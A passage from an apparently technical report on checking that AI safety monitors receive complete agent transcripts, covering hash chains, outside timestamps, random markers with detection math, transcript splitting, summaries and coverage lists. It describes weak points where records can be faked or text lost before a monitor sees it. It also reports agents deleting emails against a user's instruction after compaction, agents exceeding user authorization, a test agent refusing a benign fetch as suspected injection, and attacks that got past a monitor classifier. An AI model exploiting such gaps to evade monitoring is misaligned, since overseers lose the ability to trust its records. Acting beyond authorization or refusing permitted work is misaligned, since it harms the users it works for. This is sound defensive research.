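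The code should also write a record for every attempt, with "none" as the verdict when a call fails, so that skipped steps like those in *Telling FIBS* appear in the records.

Hashes do not replace the texts. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that if the stored contents are lost, a hash can still prove that a log existed, but nobody can recover what was in it.

### Chains and outside timestamps

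An employee could edit the input record after an incident, for example by changing the verdict in record 500 from "no concern" to "concern" or replacing the input hash with one for a complete transcript. The last field in the table makes such an edit harder to hide. Record 501 contains the hash of record 500, so if record 500 is edited, that hash no longer matches. To hide the edit, the employee would have to recompute every record from 501 to the end.

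A computer can do that quickly if the employee controls the whole log. A chain is therefore strong evidence only if someone else holds one of its later hashes. Haber and Stornetta addressed this problem in 1991, when they wanted to show that a digital document had existed by a certain date. In their scheme, a client sends a timestamping service only the document's hash, so the document stays private. The service signs a certificate that includes the time and details from the previous certificate. The service cannot easily insert a backdated document, because other clients already hold the certificates that followed. The remaining attack is to fabricate a chain of certificates longer than the most suspicious challenger would check.

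Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey applied the idea to computer logs in 1999. They assumed a machine can be trusted until an intruder takes it over, and designed the log so that the intruder cannot secretly change entries written before then. Entries written afterward have no such protection, and Agent Flight Recorder accepts the same limit.

Crosby and Wallach dropped the assumption that the log's keeper is ever honest. Their auditors demand two kinds of proof: that a given event is still in the log, and that the latest root is consistent with an earlier one. Both proofs are short, but an auditor has to request them. If the keeper knows that nobody will check a root, it can tamper with the events under it. This is probably the most relevant warning for a monitoring team, which could easily build a chain and never verify it.

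To measure what each layer adds, Bindschaedler and colleagues edited, deleted and reordered events at ten positions in an artificial log of 10,000 events. A hash chain alone revealed edits and deletions at nine of the ten positions. It missed changes to the last event, which has no successor to hold its hash. Storing the root of each batch of 100 events revealed those changes too. Neither layer revealed a fork, in which the log's keeper shows two readers different but internally consistent histories. Only comparison with roots stored outside the log revealed forks, and it did so in all ten cases. These results follow from the design, so the test mainly confirms that the software implements it correctly.

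For the outside copy, a timestamping authority can sign a root together with the time, or a public log can store it, although Laurie and colleagues warn that a log might also show different versions to different clients. Agent Flight Recorder writes its roots to a public blockchain. With 100 events per batch, it reports a cost for 100,000 events of $2.30 on a low-fee network and $6,885 on Ethereum's main network. With a blockchain, the parties to a dispute need not have agreed on a trusted intermediary beforehand. If they have, the paper acknowledges that a timestamping authority or a public log may be cheaper and simpler.

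For a monitoring team, the main benefit of any of these is the date. If the team sent a root outside the company on the day of the run, it is hard to argue that someone invented the record after an incident a week later. But a timestamp shows only that a hash existed by a certain time, not that the monitor received the text behind it.

### Logging systems built for agents

Several systems from 2026 apply these methods to agents. Agent Flight Recorder stores a structured event for each action, including the proposed tool call, any human approval, the command that ran and its result. The complete system took a median of 48 microseconds per event, which is negligible compared with a language model call. By design, it omits the model's reasoning, so an auditor could not use its log to confirm that a monitor had received that part of a transcript.

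Completeness is an explicit non-goal of the system, which protects the events that reach the recorder but does not guarantee that all of them do. An action that bypasses the recorder has no hash. The chain of batches would show that a whole batch was missing, but the log alone cannot show that someone suppressed an event before it entered a batch.

*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) shows how this can happen by accident. The system packages the evidence from each agent run, then adds a signature, a trusted timestamp and an entry in a Merkle log. Its verification rejected all three kinds of tampering tested (a changed field, a missing seal and an altered timestamp). Yet in an earlier build, the records of network calls, file events and human approvals were empty in every real run, and no error appeared. The recording component had never been connected to the process it was supposed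 to observe.

A seal on such a package would still be valid. Seyedkazemi Ardebili found the gap by listing, independently of the log, the types of evidence that each test scenario should produce and checking which were present. After the repairs, an average of 65.2% of the expected types were present. The lists included types that NovaFabric cannot yet capture, so this figure does not mean that a third of the events were lost. NovaFabric recorded all 130 expected model calls and all 430 expected calls to one class of tools.

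A second fault appeared during a large test, when the server returned a success code for 41,774 uploads but wrote no rows to its database. A monitoring team that stores input records should occasionally read them back instead of trusting the success code.

Racioppi (2026) tries to get a complete record with *Mandato*, a recording proxy between an agent and its tools. The tool servers accept connections only from the proxy, so every call to them has to pass through it. This is a sensible way to narrow the gap, though it would not cover what an agent does by any other route. Racioppi also acknowledges that an operator could suppress records before the next outside timestamp. The paper describes a design and a plan for testing it, but has no results yet.

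All of these systems were designed to record what agents do, but they could also log calls to a monitor, since a monitor is also a model called by software. NovaFabric's format for a model call already includes an input token count and a hash of the event's contents. The hash in the paper's sample starts with e3b0c4 and ends with b855, which matches the SHA-256 hash of an empty text. It is presumably a placeholder, but most readers would never notice, because they can't tell by looking at a hash whether it came from an empty text or a full transcript.

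### Where the hash and the input can part

Even intact records cannot cover text that the harness dropped before storing the transcript, such as the password line in the build example. Hashing each tool result before the harness applies any limit would at least leave evidence that a longer version had existed.

The code can also hash one text and send another. This can happen by accident if the code trims the request after hashing it. Brömme describes a deliberate version, in which a compromised logging system suppresses the real message and commits to a harmless substitute. In both cases, the hash is correct for a text that the monitor never received. It therefore matters who writes the records, because someone who controls the software can put false ones into a valid hash chain.

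Computing the hash at the right point in the code prevents most accidents of this kind. The code should hash the same block of memory that it sends, immediately before sending it, and recompute the hash for every retry. If the request passes through a gateway that rewrites prompts, the gateway should hash its own output too. Better still, the provider could return a signed hash of the request it accepted, much as the TokenProv receipts do, and the customer could compare it with the hash computed before sending.

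Hashes can't reveal a cut made after the last hash is computed. With OpenAI's "auto" setting, the customer's hash would cover the full conversation even if the model processed only half of it. The provider's token count is a better check in this case, though both could miss a small cut. Hashes computed inside protected hardware, closer to the model, could detect more of these cuts.

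## What do markers placed at known positions show?

A marker is a known string that a monitoring team inserts into the monitor's copy of a transcript, so that it can later check whether that part of the text arrived. Unlike the customer's own hash, a marker can reveal a cut that the provider makes after receiving the request, because the team can ask the monitor to repeat the string. The test has five steps:

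1. Copy the stored transcript, because inserting anything into the original would change its hash.
2. Generate a fresh random string for each marker, and keep the list of strings and positions where the preprocessing code cannot read it.
3. Insert the strings into the copy before any preprocessing.
4. Run the preprocessing and the monitor as usual.
5. Find out which strings arrived, either by searching the logged monitor input or by asking the monitor.

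In the build example, a marker might be the line "ref 7c1e94b05d2fa836" between two messages. There are about 18 quintillion strings of 16 hexadecimal digits, so a model that never received this one could not realistically guess it. Numbered labels are much weaker evidence, because a model that received "marker 6" and "marker 8" could easily infer "marker 7".

People also call markers canaries, but that word has an older use in AI research. *Reasons to care about canary strings* explains that the files of BIG-bench, a 2022 collection of tests for language models, contain a unique hexadecimal string so that developers can filter the tests out of their training data. Such a string only works if it is public and permanent, which makes it a poor marker, because a model that memorized it in training could report it without having received it.

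### Two ways to read the result

Searching the logged input for markers is exact and takes almost no time, but it can give false alarms. Some preprocessing code masks anything that looks like a password or access key, and a random string looks much like one. A marker split across two segments will not match in either. A team can catch most of these problems by testing the markers on a few short transcripts that are certain to arrive whole.

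The bigger weakness of searching a log for markers is that it misses any cut the code makes after logging the input. A team that can rebuild the input exactly learns more from comparing hashes, which cover every character. The marker search is mainly useful when preprocessing can give different results for the same transcript, or when the team needs to explain a hash mismatch quickly.

Asking the monitor to list the markers tests the whole path, including anything the provider does to the request. The monitor is told to give its verdict first and then list every marker in the text, and a program compares its list with the stored one. If the monitor returns a marker correctly, that marker almost certainly arrived. If it doesn't, the marker may be missing from the input, or the model may have overlooked it.

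The question put to the monitor has to be about the marker strings themselves, because models are bad at judging whether they received everything. Agent Ecosystem Testing's *Cursor-interpreted vs Raw* describes tests of how the code editor Cursor fetches web pages. One set of results records what the model believed it had retrieved, and the other records the byte counts and checksums of what Cursor saved to disk. The testers treat any gap between the two as a finding in its own right.

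The same project's *Platform Comparisons* reports that when a fetch through Claude's API stopped at about 20,700 characters, the model blamed JavaScript for the missing content, which hid the real cause. It also reports that agents in the coding tool Windsurf often claimed to have retrieved a full document but could not prove it when they had to write the content out. These tests concern agents reading web pages, but a monitor has the same difficulty telling how much it received.

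*Designing an agent reading test* (Carey, 2026) explains that language models tend to agree, so a model that is shown a list of criteria and asked whether it met them will usually find a way to answer yes. In Carey's test, the agent therefore reads web pages and answers questions, a form compares the strings in its answers with a known set, and a person scores the answers that need judgment. Canary strings account for 16 of the test's 20 points. A monitor's prompt should likewise omit the list of expected markers, because a model could copy the list and appear to have received everything.

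### How likely is a marker to catch a loss?

The closest worked-out theory comes from cloud storage. Juels and Kaliski, in *PORs* (2007), considered a customer who stores a large file with a backup company, keeps no copy, and wants to check that the company still has the file without downloading it. In their solution, called a proof of retrievability, the customer encrypts the file and inserts random check values, called sentinels, at random positions before uploading it. Later, the customer asks the company for the values at some of those positions. The company cannot tell sentinels from encrypted data, so it cannot delete the data and keep only the sentinels.

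If the company has damaged 20% of the file, each sentinel the customer requests has about a 1 in 5 chance of revealing the damage. After hundreds of requests, the company is almost certain to be caught. Each sentinel can be used only once, because requesting it reveals its position to the company.

The same reasoning applies to markers. Suppose that preprocessing removes a fraction *f* of the transcript without regard to where the markers are. A marker at a random position is in the removed part with probability *f*, so it survives with probability 1 − *f*. If the team places *m* markers independently, they all survive with probability (1 − *f*)^*m*. The chance of losing at least one, and so of detecting the cut, is:

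chance of detection = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*m*

The table applies this to the 412,000-token transcript from the earlier examples.

| Share removed | Tokens removed | 20 markers | 300 markers | 3,000 markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82,400 | 98.8% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 20,600 | 64.2% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 4,120 | 18.2% | 95.1% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 412 | 2.0% | 25.9% | 95.0% |

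Twenty markers are plenty for the large accidents, such as an automatic setting that drops a fifth of the conversation. They are nearly useless against the loss of a single tool call. To find how many markers give a 95% chance of detection, set the chance that all of them survive to 5% and solve for *m*:

*m* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *f*) ≈ 3 ÷ *f*

For a loss of 0.1%, this gives about 3,000 markers. If each one takes 20 tokens, they add 60,000 tokens, or about 15% of the transcript. Catching the loss of a 300-token tool call with the same confidence would take about 4,100 markers and 82,000 tokens. That many markers could push the input over the limit the team was worried about.

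A small loss is easier to find if it recurs in every run. If a bug removes 0.1% of each transcript and each transcript has 20 markers, the team has a 95% chance of noticing the bug within 150 runs, which contain 3,000 markers. This helps the team maintain the software, but it doesn't show whether the monitor received all of a single input.

Juels and Kaliski proved a more conservative bound, in which the chance of detection is at least 1 − (1 − ε/4)^*q* for *q* requested sentinels and a damaged fraction ε. They divide ε by 4 because the archive may answer inconsistently. They count a block as damaged if the archive returns it correctly less than three-quarters of the time, so requests for a damaged block may fail only about a quarter of the time. In their example, a customer stores a 2-gigabyte file with a million sentinels and requests 1,000 of them in each check. If 0.5% of the file is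 damaged, one check has at least a 71.3% chance of detecting it, and the chance that 12 checks all miss it is less than one in a million.

The simpler formula would give 99.3% for a single check. It is right for searching a log, because a string is either in the logged text or not. The more cautious approach makes sense when the monitor reports the markers, because its answers can vary.

### Spacing markers evenly

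Evenly spaced markers detect long cuts more reliably than randomly placed ones, although random placement makes the calculation simple. Suppose the team puts 21 markers in the 412,000-token transcript, one at the beginning and then one every 20,600 tokens through to the end. A continuous cut that misses every marker has to fit between two neighboring markers, so any continuous cut longer than 20,600 tokens removes at least one. Twenty randomly placed markers would catch a cut of that size only 64.2% of the time.

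For cuts shorter than the spacing between markers, the chance of detection is roughly the length of the cut divided by the spacing. With markers 20,600 tokens apart, a missing 300-token tool call would be caught about 1.5% of the time (300 ÷ 20,600), no better than with randomly placed markers.

Evenly spaced markers also show where text is missing. In the coverage example, the provider's token count implied that 215,000 transcript tokens never reached the monitor, but it didn't show which ones. If the first 11 markers are missing and the other ten arrived, the cut started at the beginning and ended somewhere between token 206,000 and token 226,600. That range is consistent with the token count, and it means the monitor never received the user's original request.

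Other patterns suggest other causes:

| Which markers arrive | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| None from the beginning | The service dropped the oldest items, as OpenAI's "auto" does |
| None from the middle | The code shortened the input from the middle, as in *StopLoss* |
| None from the end | The code stopped copying at a length limit |
| None from tool outputs | A filter removed the tool outputs |
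| None from late in long messages | The code limits the length of each message, as in Im's digest |
| All of them, in the wrong order | The service reordered the text, as Cohere's "AUTO" does |
| One of them twice, another not at all | The code sent one segment twice and skipped another |

Carey found the pattern of missing strings more interesting than the score. An agent with 12 points might have missed all the content behind tabs on a web page, or everything after the first 40,000 characters, and these faults need different fixes.

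Evenly spaced markers can miss losses that follow a regular pattern. If a team had put one marker at the start of every message, Im's digest would have kept the marker for every message it included, even though much of the text was gone. Placing each marker at a random point within its message avoids having to guess which part the code keeps.

### Where the comparison with stored files fails

Encryption hides the markers in a stored file, but the monitor has to be able to read its input. Random strings stand out in ordinary text, so any software that handles the transcript could recognize the markers and treat them differently from the surrounding text, whether or not it was designed to. For example, a tool that ranks passages by relevance might drop every marker as noise or keep every one because it is unusual. In both cases, the markers would be misleading evidence of how much of the remaining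 transcript the monitor received.

The best remedy is to use the transcript's own text. Juels and Kaliski describe a variant in which ordinary blocks of the file serve as sentinels. They also point out that a customer who kept a copy of the file could compare random blocks with it and would not need their scheme. A monitoring team normally has such a copy, the stored transcript. A program can choose random passages that occur only once in it and search for them in the logged input. This adds no tokens, so checking 3,000 passages is hardly more work than checking 20, and there is no special string for the software to recognize.

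Real text also works when the team asks the monitor directly, provided the answer is hard to guess. Agent transcripts contain many suitable details, such as process numbers, the exact duration of a test or the identifier of a code change. The name of the main program would be a bad choice because a model could infer it from almost any part of the run.

Small losses matter more in a transcript than in an archive. Juels and Kaliski store the file with spare data from an error-correcting code. In their example, the code adds 32 blocks to every 223 and can repair up to 16 damaged blocks in each group of 255. If the company corrupts three random bits, the sentinels will probably not reveal it, but the customer can still recover the whole file, so the sentinels only have to detect damage too extensive to repair. A transcript has no spare data, and nobody could reconstruct a missing password line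 from the messages on either side of it. The 2% chance of noticing a 0.1% loss is therefore a serious weakness here, though it would be tolerable for their file.

Their proof also assumes that the archive behaves the same way during a check as it does when the customer wants the file back. They concede that a malicious archive could pass every check and then refuse to return the file. Monitoring software can break this assumption by accident. If a team uses markers only in a test environment with a higher length limit than the real one, the test will succeed while real inputs lose text. Markers in a random sample of real runs are better evidence.

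A model that summarizes a transcript may copy a marker and leave out the command next to it, or drop the marker as meaningless and keep the command. Whether a marker survives is therefore weak evidence of whether the substance did, so summaries need separate checks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, each compaction of an agent's coding session can likewise leave out details about why a fix failed or how a component behaves. OpenAI's new model can instead keep notes and search its earlier context, including test results that the notes don't mention.

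### Can markers change the verdict?

A marker adds text to the transcript that neither the agent nor its tools produced. If the marker is a random string, a monitor that checks for leaked credentials or coded messages could mistake it for either one and raise a false alarm about the agent. The monitor could also use part of its reasoning on the markers.

Tests with web-reading agents show that signs of a test can change what a model does. *Friction*, a note from the Agent Ecosystem Testing project, describes an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 that refused to fetch a test page because it suspected prompt injection, or text planted to take control of a model. The agent objected to the name of the page's repository, the tool names in the prompt and an instruction not to proceed to other tests. It also treated the test's ID number and file size as false signs of legitimacy.

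Carey describes the opposite effect, in which agents that recognized an evaluation tried harder, for example by retrying or scanning more carefully. A monitor that did the same would perform better on marked transcripts than on ordinary ones, so a team that tested it only on marked transcripts would overestimate its accuracy.

Neither source tested monitors, so each team has to measure how much markers affect verdicts in its own setup. It can run the monitor on the same few hundred transcripts with and without markers and count how many verdicts change. Because a model can give different verdicts on identical input, the team should also run the unmarked transcripts twice to measure that variation. Only changes beyond it are due to the markers.

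Explaining the markers in the monitor's instructions helps keep the monitor from attributing them to the agent, but it also makes the test more obvious. A less obvious method is to leave the transcript unmarked, obtain the verdict, and then send the same transcript in a second call that asks about real details in it. Caching makes the second call fairly cheap. If the provider reports that it read nearly all of the input from the cache, the two calls probably used the same text. This is still weaker than evidence from the call that produced the verdict.

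### How often do models overlook text they received?

Asking the monitor for markers is a version of the standard needle-in-a-haystack test. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes this test as planting a fact at a chosen depth in a long text and asking the model for it. Strong models now get nearly everything right on the basic version, so researchers have moved to harder ones, such as MRCR v2, which hides several items in the same text.

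*Claude Opus 4.6 targets research workflows with 1M-token context window* (Buntz, 2026) reported in February that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% on a test with eight items placed in a million tokens, while the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 18.5%. The table adds models with scores at two lengths, taken from Buntz, OpenAI and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*. OpenAI and Google use their own versions of the test, so small differences between their models mean little.

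| Model | Score on shorter inputs | Score on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% at 128,000 tokens | 26.3% at 1 million |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 91.8% at 128,000 tokens | 54.0% at 1 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% at 256,000 to 512,000 | 73.8% at 512,000 to 1 million |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% at 256,000 to 512,000 | 96.3% at 512,000 to 1 million |

The best models get nearly perfect scores on this test, so a marker that GPT-6 Astra fails to report is probably missing from its input. But a team that monitors every run may choose a cheaper model, and results for those are mixed. At 128,000 tokens, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports scores of 97.0% for Gemini 3.7 Flash itself, 93.5% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 81.5% for Claude Sonnet 5. If Gemini 3.6 Flash failed to report a marker in a million-token transcript, that would be very weak evidence that the marker was missing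 from its input.

Even a monitor with good recall produces false alarms when there are many markers. Suppose it reports each marker in its input with 96% probability, and its misses are independent. With 20 markers, it would report all of them in only 44% of complete inputs (0.96^20), so more than half of complete inputs would seem to have lost something. It would miss three particular consecutive markers in only about one in 15,600 complete inputs (0.04^3). In practice, misses probably cluster, which makes such runs more common, but a run is still a much better reason to investigate than one missing marker.

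Markers that look alike can make recall harder. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026), a paper on letting models use text beyond their normal window, tests whether text arrived by planting a seven-digit code far back in a document. A distinctive word introduces the code, and the model is asked for the code by that word. A harder test plants three codes in the same format and asks for one of them, and competition between the codes causes failures. Twenty identical-looking markers could compete in the same way, so asking for a list of all markers is safer than asking which one stood in a certain place.

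The paper also includes a control that monitoring teams could copy. The researchers ask the same questions when the model has only a fixed opening passage and the most recent text, and cannot retrieve the rest. This measures how often a model answers correctly without access to the planted text. A team using real details as markers could run the same control to find out which questions are too easy to guess.

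A model that can report every marker may still be poor at using what it received. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) compares different model designs, including linear models, whose computation per token stays constant as the input grows. On simple needle tests with about 500 tokens, all 24 configurations scored between 99.4% and 100%. Two of the linear models, trained on passages of only 4,000 tokens, also scored 100% on the easiest needle test at 8,000 tokens. Yet the linear models did worse on a harder recall task at every length, so a high score on an easy needle test doesn't show that a model handles long texts well.

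A relevant document is harder to find than a literal string. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) gave Gemini-3-flash a collection of documents and 400 search queries, and asked it for the codes of the relevant documents. Its first choice was right 95.0% of the time with 500 documents but only 16.2% of the time with 10,000, although the right document was still in the input. Monitoring is more like this task than like copying out a marker, because the monitor has to recognize a suspicious action without knowing in advance what it will look like.

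Frontier models used as monitors also miss more dangerous actions in longer transcripts. If a monitor returns every marker, the team has good evidence that long inputs reach it, but they still have to measure how often it catches violations in transcripts of that length.

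## How can completeness be checked when the transcript is meant to be shortened?

Some monitors work better with part of a transcript than with all of it. In the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a second model called the classifier acts as a monitor during the run rather than afterward, reviewing risky actions and blocking them if necessary. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a version in which the classifier received only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removed the agent's other text and all tool outputs.

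Each removal helps keep the classifier from being misled. An agent can write persuasive justifications for a dangerous action, for instance that the user had implicitly approved it, and a classifier that read them might agree. Tool outputs can contain prompt injections, which a classifier can't follow if it never receives them. If a file tells the agent to post passwords to a website, the classifier doesn't need the file, because the tool call shows that the agent is about to post passwords, which the user never asked for.

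Anthropic also found that adding the agent's messages and the tool results lowered the monitor's performance on a test set of overeager actions, in which the agent goes beyond what the user authorized. Anthropic doesn't report the size of the drop, and it had only 52 real overeager actions, so this is weak evidence for a general rule. A version that received only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked things users had clearly asked for. More broadly, *How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?* reports that current monitors often perform better with less information.

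Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier can't determine where a detail came from. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the agent may have found the name in a query result or made it up. Anthropic accepts this uncertainty in return for protection against planted instructions.

An auditor needs an up-to-date description of the rules to check whether a reduction like this follows them. Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, already describes a different input for the classifier. The classifier no longer receives read-only tool calls such as file searches, but it does receive CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the agent. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code also reports to the classifier whether any exists.

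Some of the additions came after the safety organization Apollo Research found attacks in a test that got past the classifier. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the company responded mainly by giving the classifier more context. The classifier's miss rate on the synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%, so the shortest input was evidently not the best one. Anyone who checks an old verdict also needs the description that applied when the verdict was issued.

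The documentation also warns of an unintended loss. The classifier enforces limits that a user states in conversation, such as "don't push", but it rereads them from the transcript at every check. If compaction has removed the message, the classifier can no longer enforce the limit. The filter would still follow its rule by keeping every remaining user message, so a completeness check has to start from the full stored transcript, not the compacted conversation.

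Anthropic gives this list of inputs only for requests that Claude Code sends to the classifier. In many sessions, Anthropic's server now reviews actions as part of the agent's own model requests, so there is no separate classifier call whose tokens a customer could count. If the server returns no verdict, Claude Code denies the action, so a missing review at least doesn't count as approval.

### Filtering by fixed rules

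A fixed filter is the easiest reduction to check, because an auditor can use the input record to rerun it and compare hashes. (Proving that a particular program ran on the company's machine is harder and requires attestation.)

Rerunning the filter requires everything it used the first time, and some of that may not be in the transcript. CLAUDE.md can change between runs, and the state of unsaved work can change within seconds. The monitoring software has to store both as they were at the time of the judgment, or nobody can rebuild the input.

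Rebuilding a monitor's input also requires the software version that produced it. In April 2026, Inspect Scout began to distinguish a model's full reasoning from summarized or redacted reasoning when it turns messages into text, according to release notes from Meridian Labs (2026). An auditor who used the new version to rebuild an input from March could find a mismatch even if nothing was missing from the original. In May, the library changed the meaning of "depth", a setting that limits how many levels of nested agents a scan covers. A team that did not change its setting could have monitored different parts of its runs after the upgrade.

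An exact match shows that the software applied its rules, but the rules may be faulty. *Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026) converted 300 customer-service transcripts into text for its monitors. Half came from GPT-4o agents, and the text for those left out the tool calls, as the researchers acknowledge. Rerunning their code would reproduce the omission, so every hash would match.

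Counting the messages of each type before and after filtering, separately for each agent model, would catch this kind of problem. If the filter is supposed to keep tool calls but their count drops to zero across all GPT-4o runs, something is wrong with the filter.

### Splitting over several calls

When software splits a transcript, the pieces together must contain every message the filter kept, in the original order. Inspect Scout has split long transcripts automatically since March 2026, but many teams write their own splitting code, which can easily lose a message at a boundary.

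In a short version of the build run, the harness did store the log with the password line. The code allows at most 8,000 tokens per piece.

| Message | Content | Tokens | Correct piece | Piece with a bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User's request | 200 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Command to run the tests | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Test output | 5,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Command to build | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | Build log with the password line | 6,000 | 2 | None |
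| 6 | Command to apply a fix | 100 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | New build output | 1,500 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | Agent's final answer | 300 | 2 | 2 |

The first four messages total 5,400 tokens. Adding the log would bring the piece to 11,400, so the code ends the piece before the log. The next piece should start with the log, but because of the bug it starts with message 6. The monitor receives two pieces, of 5,400 and 1,900 tokens, and finds nothing wrong in either, so the combined verdict is "no concern".

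To find the gap, a program lists the message identifiers in each piece, joins the lists and compares the result with the stored transcript. Here the pieces contain messages 1–4 and 6–8, so message 5 is missing. If a message is longer than a piece, the program must also compare character ranges within it.

The identifiers must come from the stored transcript, because labels added later can hide a missing message. Meridian Labs explains that Inspect Scout numbers messages as it converts them to text and continues the count from one piece of the transcript to the next. If message 5 of 8 disappeared before that step, message 6 would be labeled M5, and the monitor would receive M1 to M7 with no gap. Inspect Scout can trace each label back to the original message's identifier, which would reveal the loss.

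Each piece also needs a verdict. By default, Inspect Scout retries up to three times when a content filter blocks an answer. If a piece still has no answer, the code that combines the results shouldn't count it as a "no". Even when the monitor receives every message and answers for every piece, the combining rule can exclude most of those answers from the final verdict. With "last", the reported value comes from the final piece alone, and with "majority", a single "yes" among five pieces is outvoted.

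Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, recommend splitting long transcripts because models often struggle with them, but note that some signals, such as inconsistency across a conversation, need the full context. They decided against splitting for their own example, a scanner that detects agents refusing a task, because an agent can refuse at first and comply later, and a model that received only the first piece would get the wrong impression.

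### Summaries

A summary is supposed to differ from its source, so it can't be verified by checking that the two match. Storing the summary proves what the monitor input contained, but not what the summarizer left out.

The clearest measurements of this loss concern an agent's own context, not a monitor's. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, studied instructions that limit how an agent does its work, such as "do not delete any emails until I confirm". They inserted such instructions into conversations and agent transcripts, most about 100,000 tokens long, and ran several compaction methods on them. GPT-5.4 then judged whether each instruction was still present, and found that 17% survived on average.

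That average covers very different methods. Keeping only the last five turns preserved almost none of the instructions when they came at the start. GPT-5.4-mini, summarizing longer inputs, kept up to 98% of the instructions in one setting and as little as 6.7% in another. Some methods also retained much more on short inputs, reaching about 90% at 10,000 tokens. The 17% average is therefore good evidence that compaction often loses instructions, but it can't be used to estimate reliably how much a particular summarizer will lose.

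In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to act until they said so. It deleted nothing before compaction, but in 30 of 100 sessions it deleted emails afterward. In 28 of those 30, the summary omitted the instruction. A monitor given the same summary would see the deletions but not the instruction they violated.

Nagarajan and colleagues got more encouraging results with summaries written for monitors. One model wrote a factual record of each agent run without knowing which rules would be checked. A second model, the monitor, then judged compliance from the record alone. In tests on 900 runs with eight sets of rules, the monitor did at least as well with the records as with the full transcripts on every set, and was significantly more accurate on four. On one benchmark it read about 2,100 tokens per check instead of 30,000.

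The monitor was less accurate with the records when the evidence was in long command outputs or in the wording of messages. The researchers measured accuracy as the probability that a monitor gives a violating run a higher suspicion score than a compliant one, so guessing would score 0.5. On runs in which agents operated a computer, the monitor scored 0.896 with full transcripts and 0.770 with the records. The password line is this kind of evidence because it is a detail in a long output.

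Three checks can narrow the uncertainty about a summary.

Identifier matching is exact and takes little compute. A program extracts file names, email addresses, amounts and similar strings from the original, then searches the summary for them. Nagarajan and colleagues applied this idea to 611 completed actions. In records written as a narrative, 71% of the actions appeared together with their recipient, amount or file. When the same model filled in a form with fixed sections, 30% did. In one case, the model reduced ten purchases to a single line and left out an amount needed to check a spending rule.

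But a false statement can still contain a matching string. "The agent did not open secrets.txt" would pass because it contains the right file name, even if the agent had opened the file. An instruction such as "wait for my approval" has no identifier to search for.

Pinning avoids rewriting the most important items. Before summarization, the software copies them to a separate list, which it later attaches to the summary unchanged. A program can then confirm that the two copies match. Wang and colleagues used a small model to collect constraints from the user's messages, and retention rose above 90% in all three of their scenarios. Most of the lost constraints were ones the small model had failed to collect, and comparing the two lists would not reveal those. A bigger limitation for a monitor is that a team can pin known items, such as the user's rules and every command that deletes files,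 but not a suspicious line that nobody has recognized yet.

A model can also compare the transcript with the summary and judge whether the summary kept the meaning. This works with paraphrases, but the result is another model's opinion, so the software should store the prompt and the answer for later review. A model comparing the whole transcript would have to read the text that was too long for the monitor. Comparing one passage at a time avoids this but takes more calls. In the compaction study, GPT-5.4's judgments were consistent with those of a second model and a human annotator, but its task was fairly easy because it had to look for one known instruction. Judging whether a summary has left out anything important is much harder.

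### A coverage list

Real preprocessing often combines all of these methods, and a single coverage percentage says little about the result. A coverage list is more informative. It gives every message in the stored transcript one of three statuses: verbatim, removed under a named rule, or summarized in a named passage. For a run of 1,024 messages, it might look like this:

| Messages | Status | Rule or location | How to check it |
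|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Removed | Rule 1, system messages | Rerun the rule |
| 2 | Verbatim | Piece 1 | Compare hashes |
| 3–650 | Summarized | Passage A, piece 1 | Match identifiers and pinned items |
| 651–699 | Verbatim | Piece 1 | Compare hashes |
| 700 | None | None | Fails, because nothing accounts for it |
| 701–1,024 | Verbatim | Piece 2 | Compare hashes |

One message is removed, 648 are summarized and 374 are verbatim. That accounts for 1,023 of the 1,024 messages, leaving one unaccounted for. If the code keeps only part of a message, the entry should give character ranges. For the digest in Im's customer-service experiment, the entry for a long message would mark the first 800 characters as verbatim and the rest as removed under the length limit.

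The preprocessing code can write the list as it builds the input, but a separate program should check the list against both the original transcript and the shortened one. Otherwise, the code might list message 700 as verbatim because it ran the step that adds the message, even if the message is missing or altered in the shortened transcript.

"Verbatim" means that the exact text is in the input, while "summarized" means only that the summarizer was given the messages and that a particular passage is supposed to represent them. In this example, a team could truthfully say that it accounted for 99.9% of the messages, but saying that the monitor received 36.5% of them word for word would be more informative.

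### Records at each transfer

A coverage list describes one step, from the transcript to the monitor input. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, propose similar records for the earlier steps, in which the harness moves the agent's state between the prompt, the stored history, long-term memory and the outside environment. They identify eight kinds of transfer, including compaction, writing to memory and delegating work to another agent.

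At each transfer, the harness adds a record to a hash chain. The record includes the identifiers and hashes of the text that went in and came out, and the results of any checks. For compaction, which gets special attention partly because of the 17% result, the record shows which identifiers and pinned constraints survived and where to find the full transcript. A program matches the identifiers, and a model judges whether each constraint is still in the summary. If one is missing, a fixed rule blocks or repairs the summary.

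Shah and Kathrotia tested the system on 240 runs. Half were normal, and half contained a planted fault from one of six families, such as a constraint lost in compaction or an old approval used twice.

| What the log contained | Faulty runs detected | Normal runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% |
| Standard events from OpenTelemetry, a common logging format | 23.3% | 35.0% |
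| Transfer records, exact checks only | 91.7% | 0% |
| Transfer records, exact and model-based checks | 98.3% | 0% |

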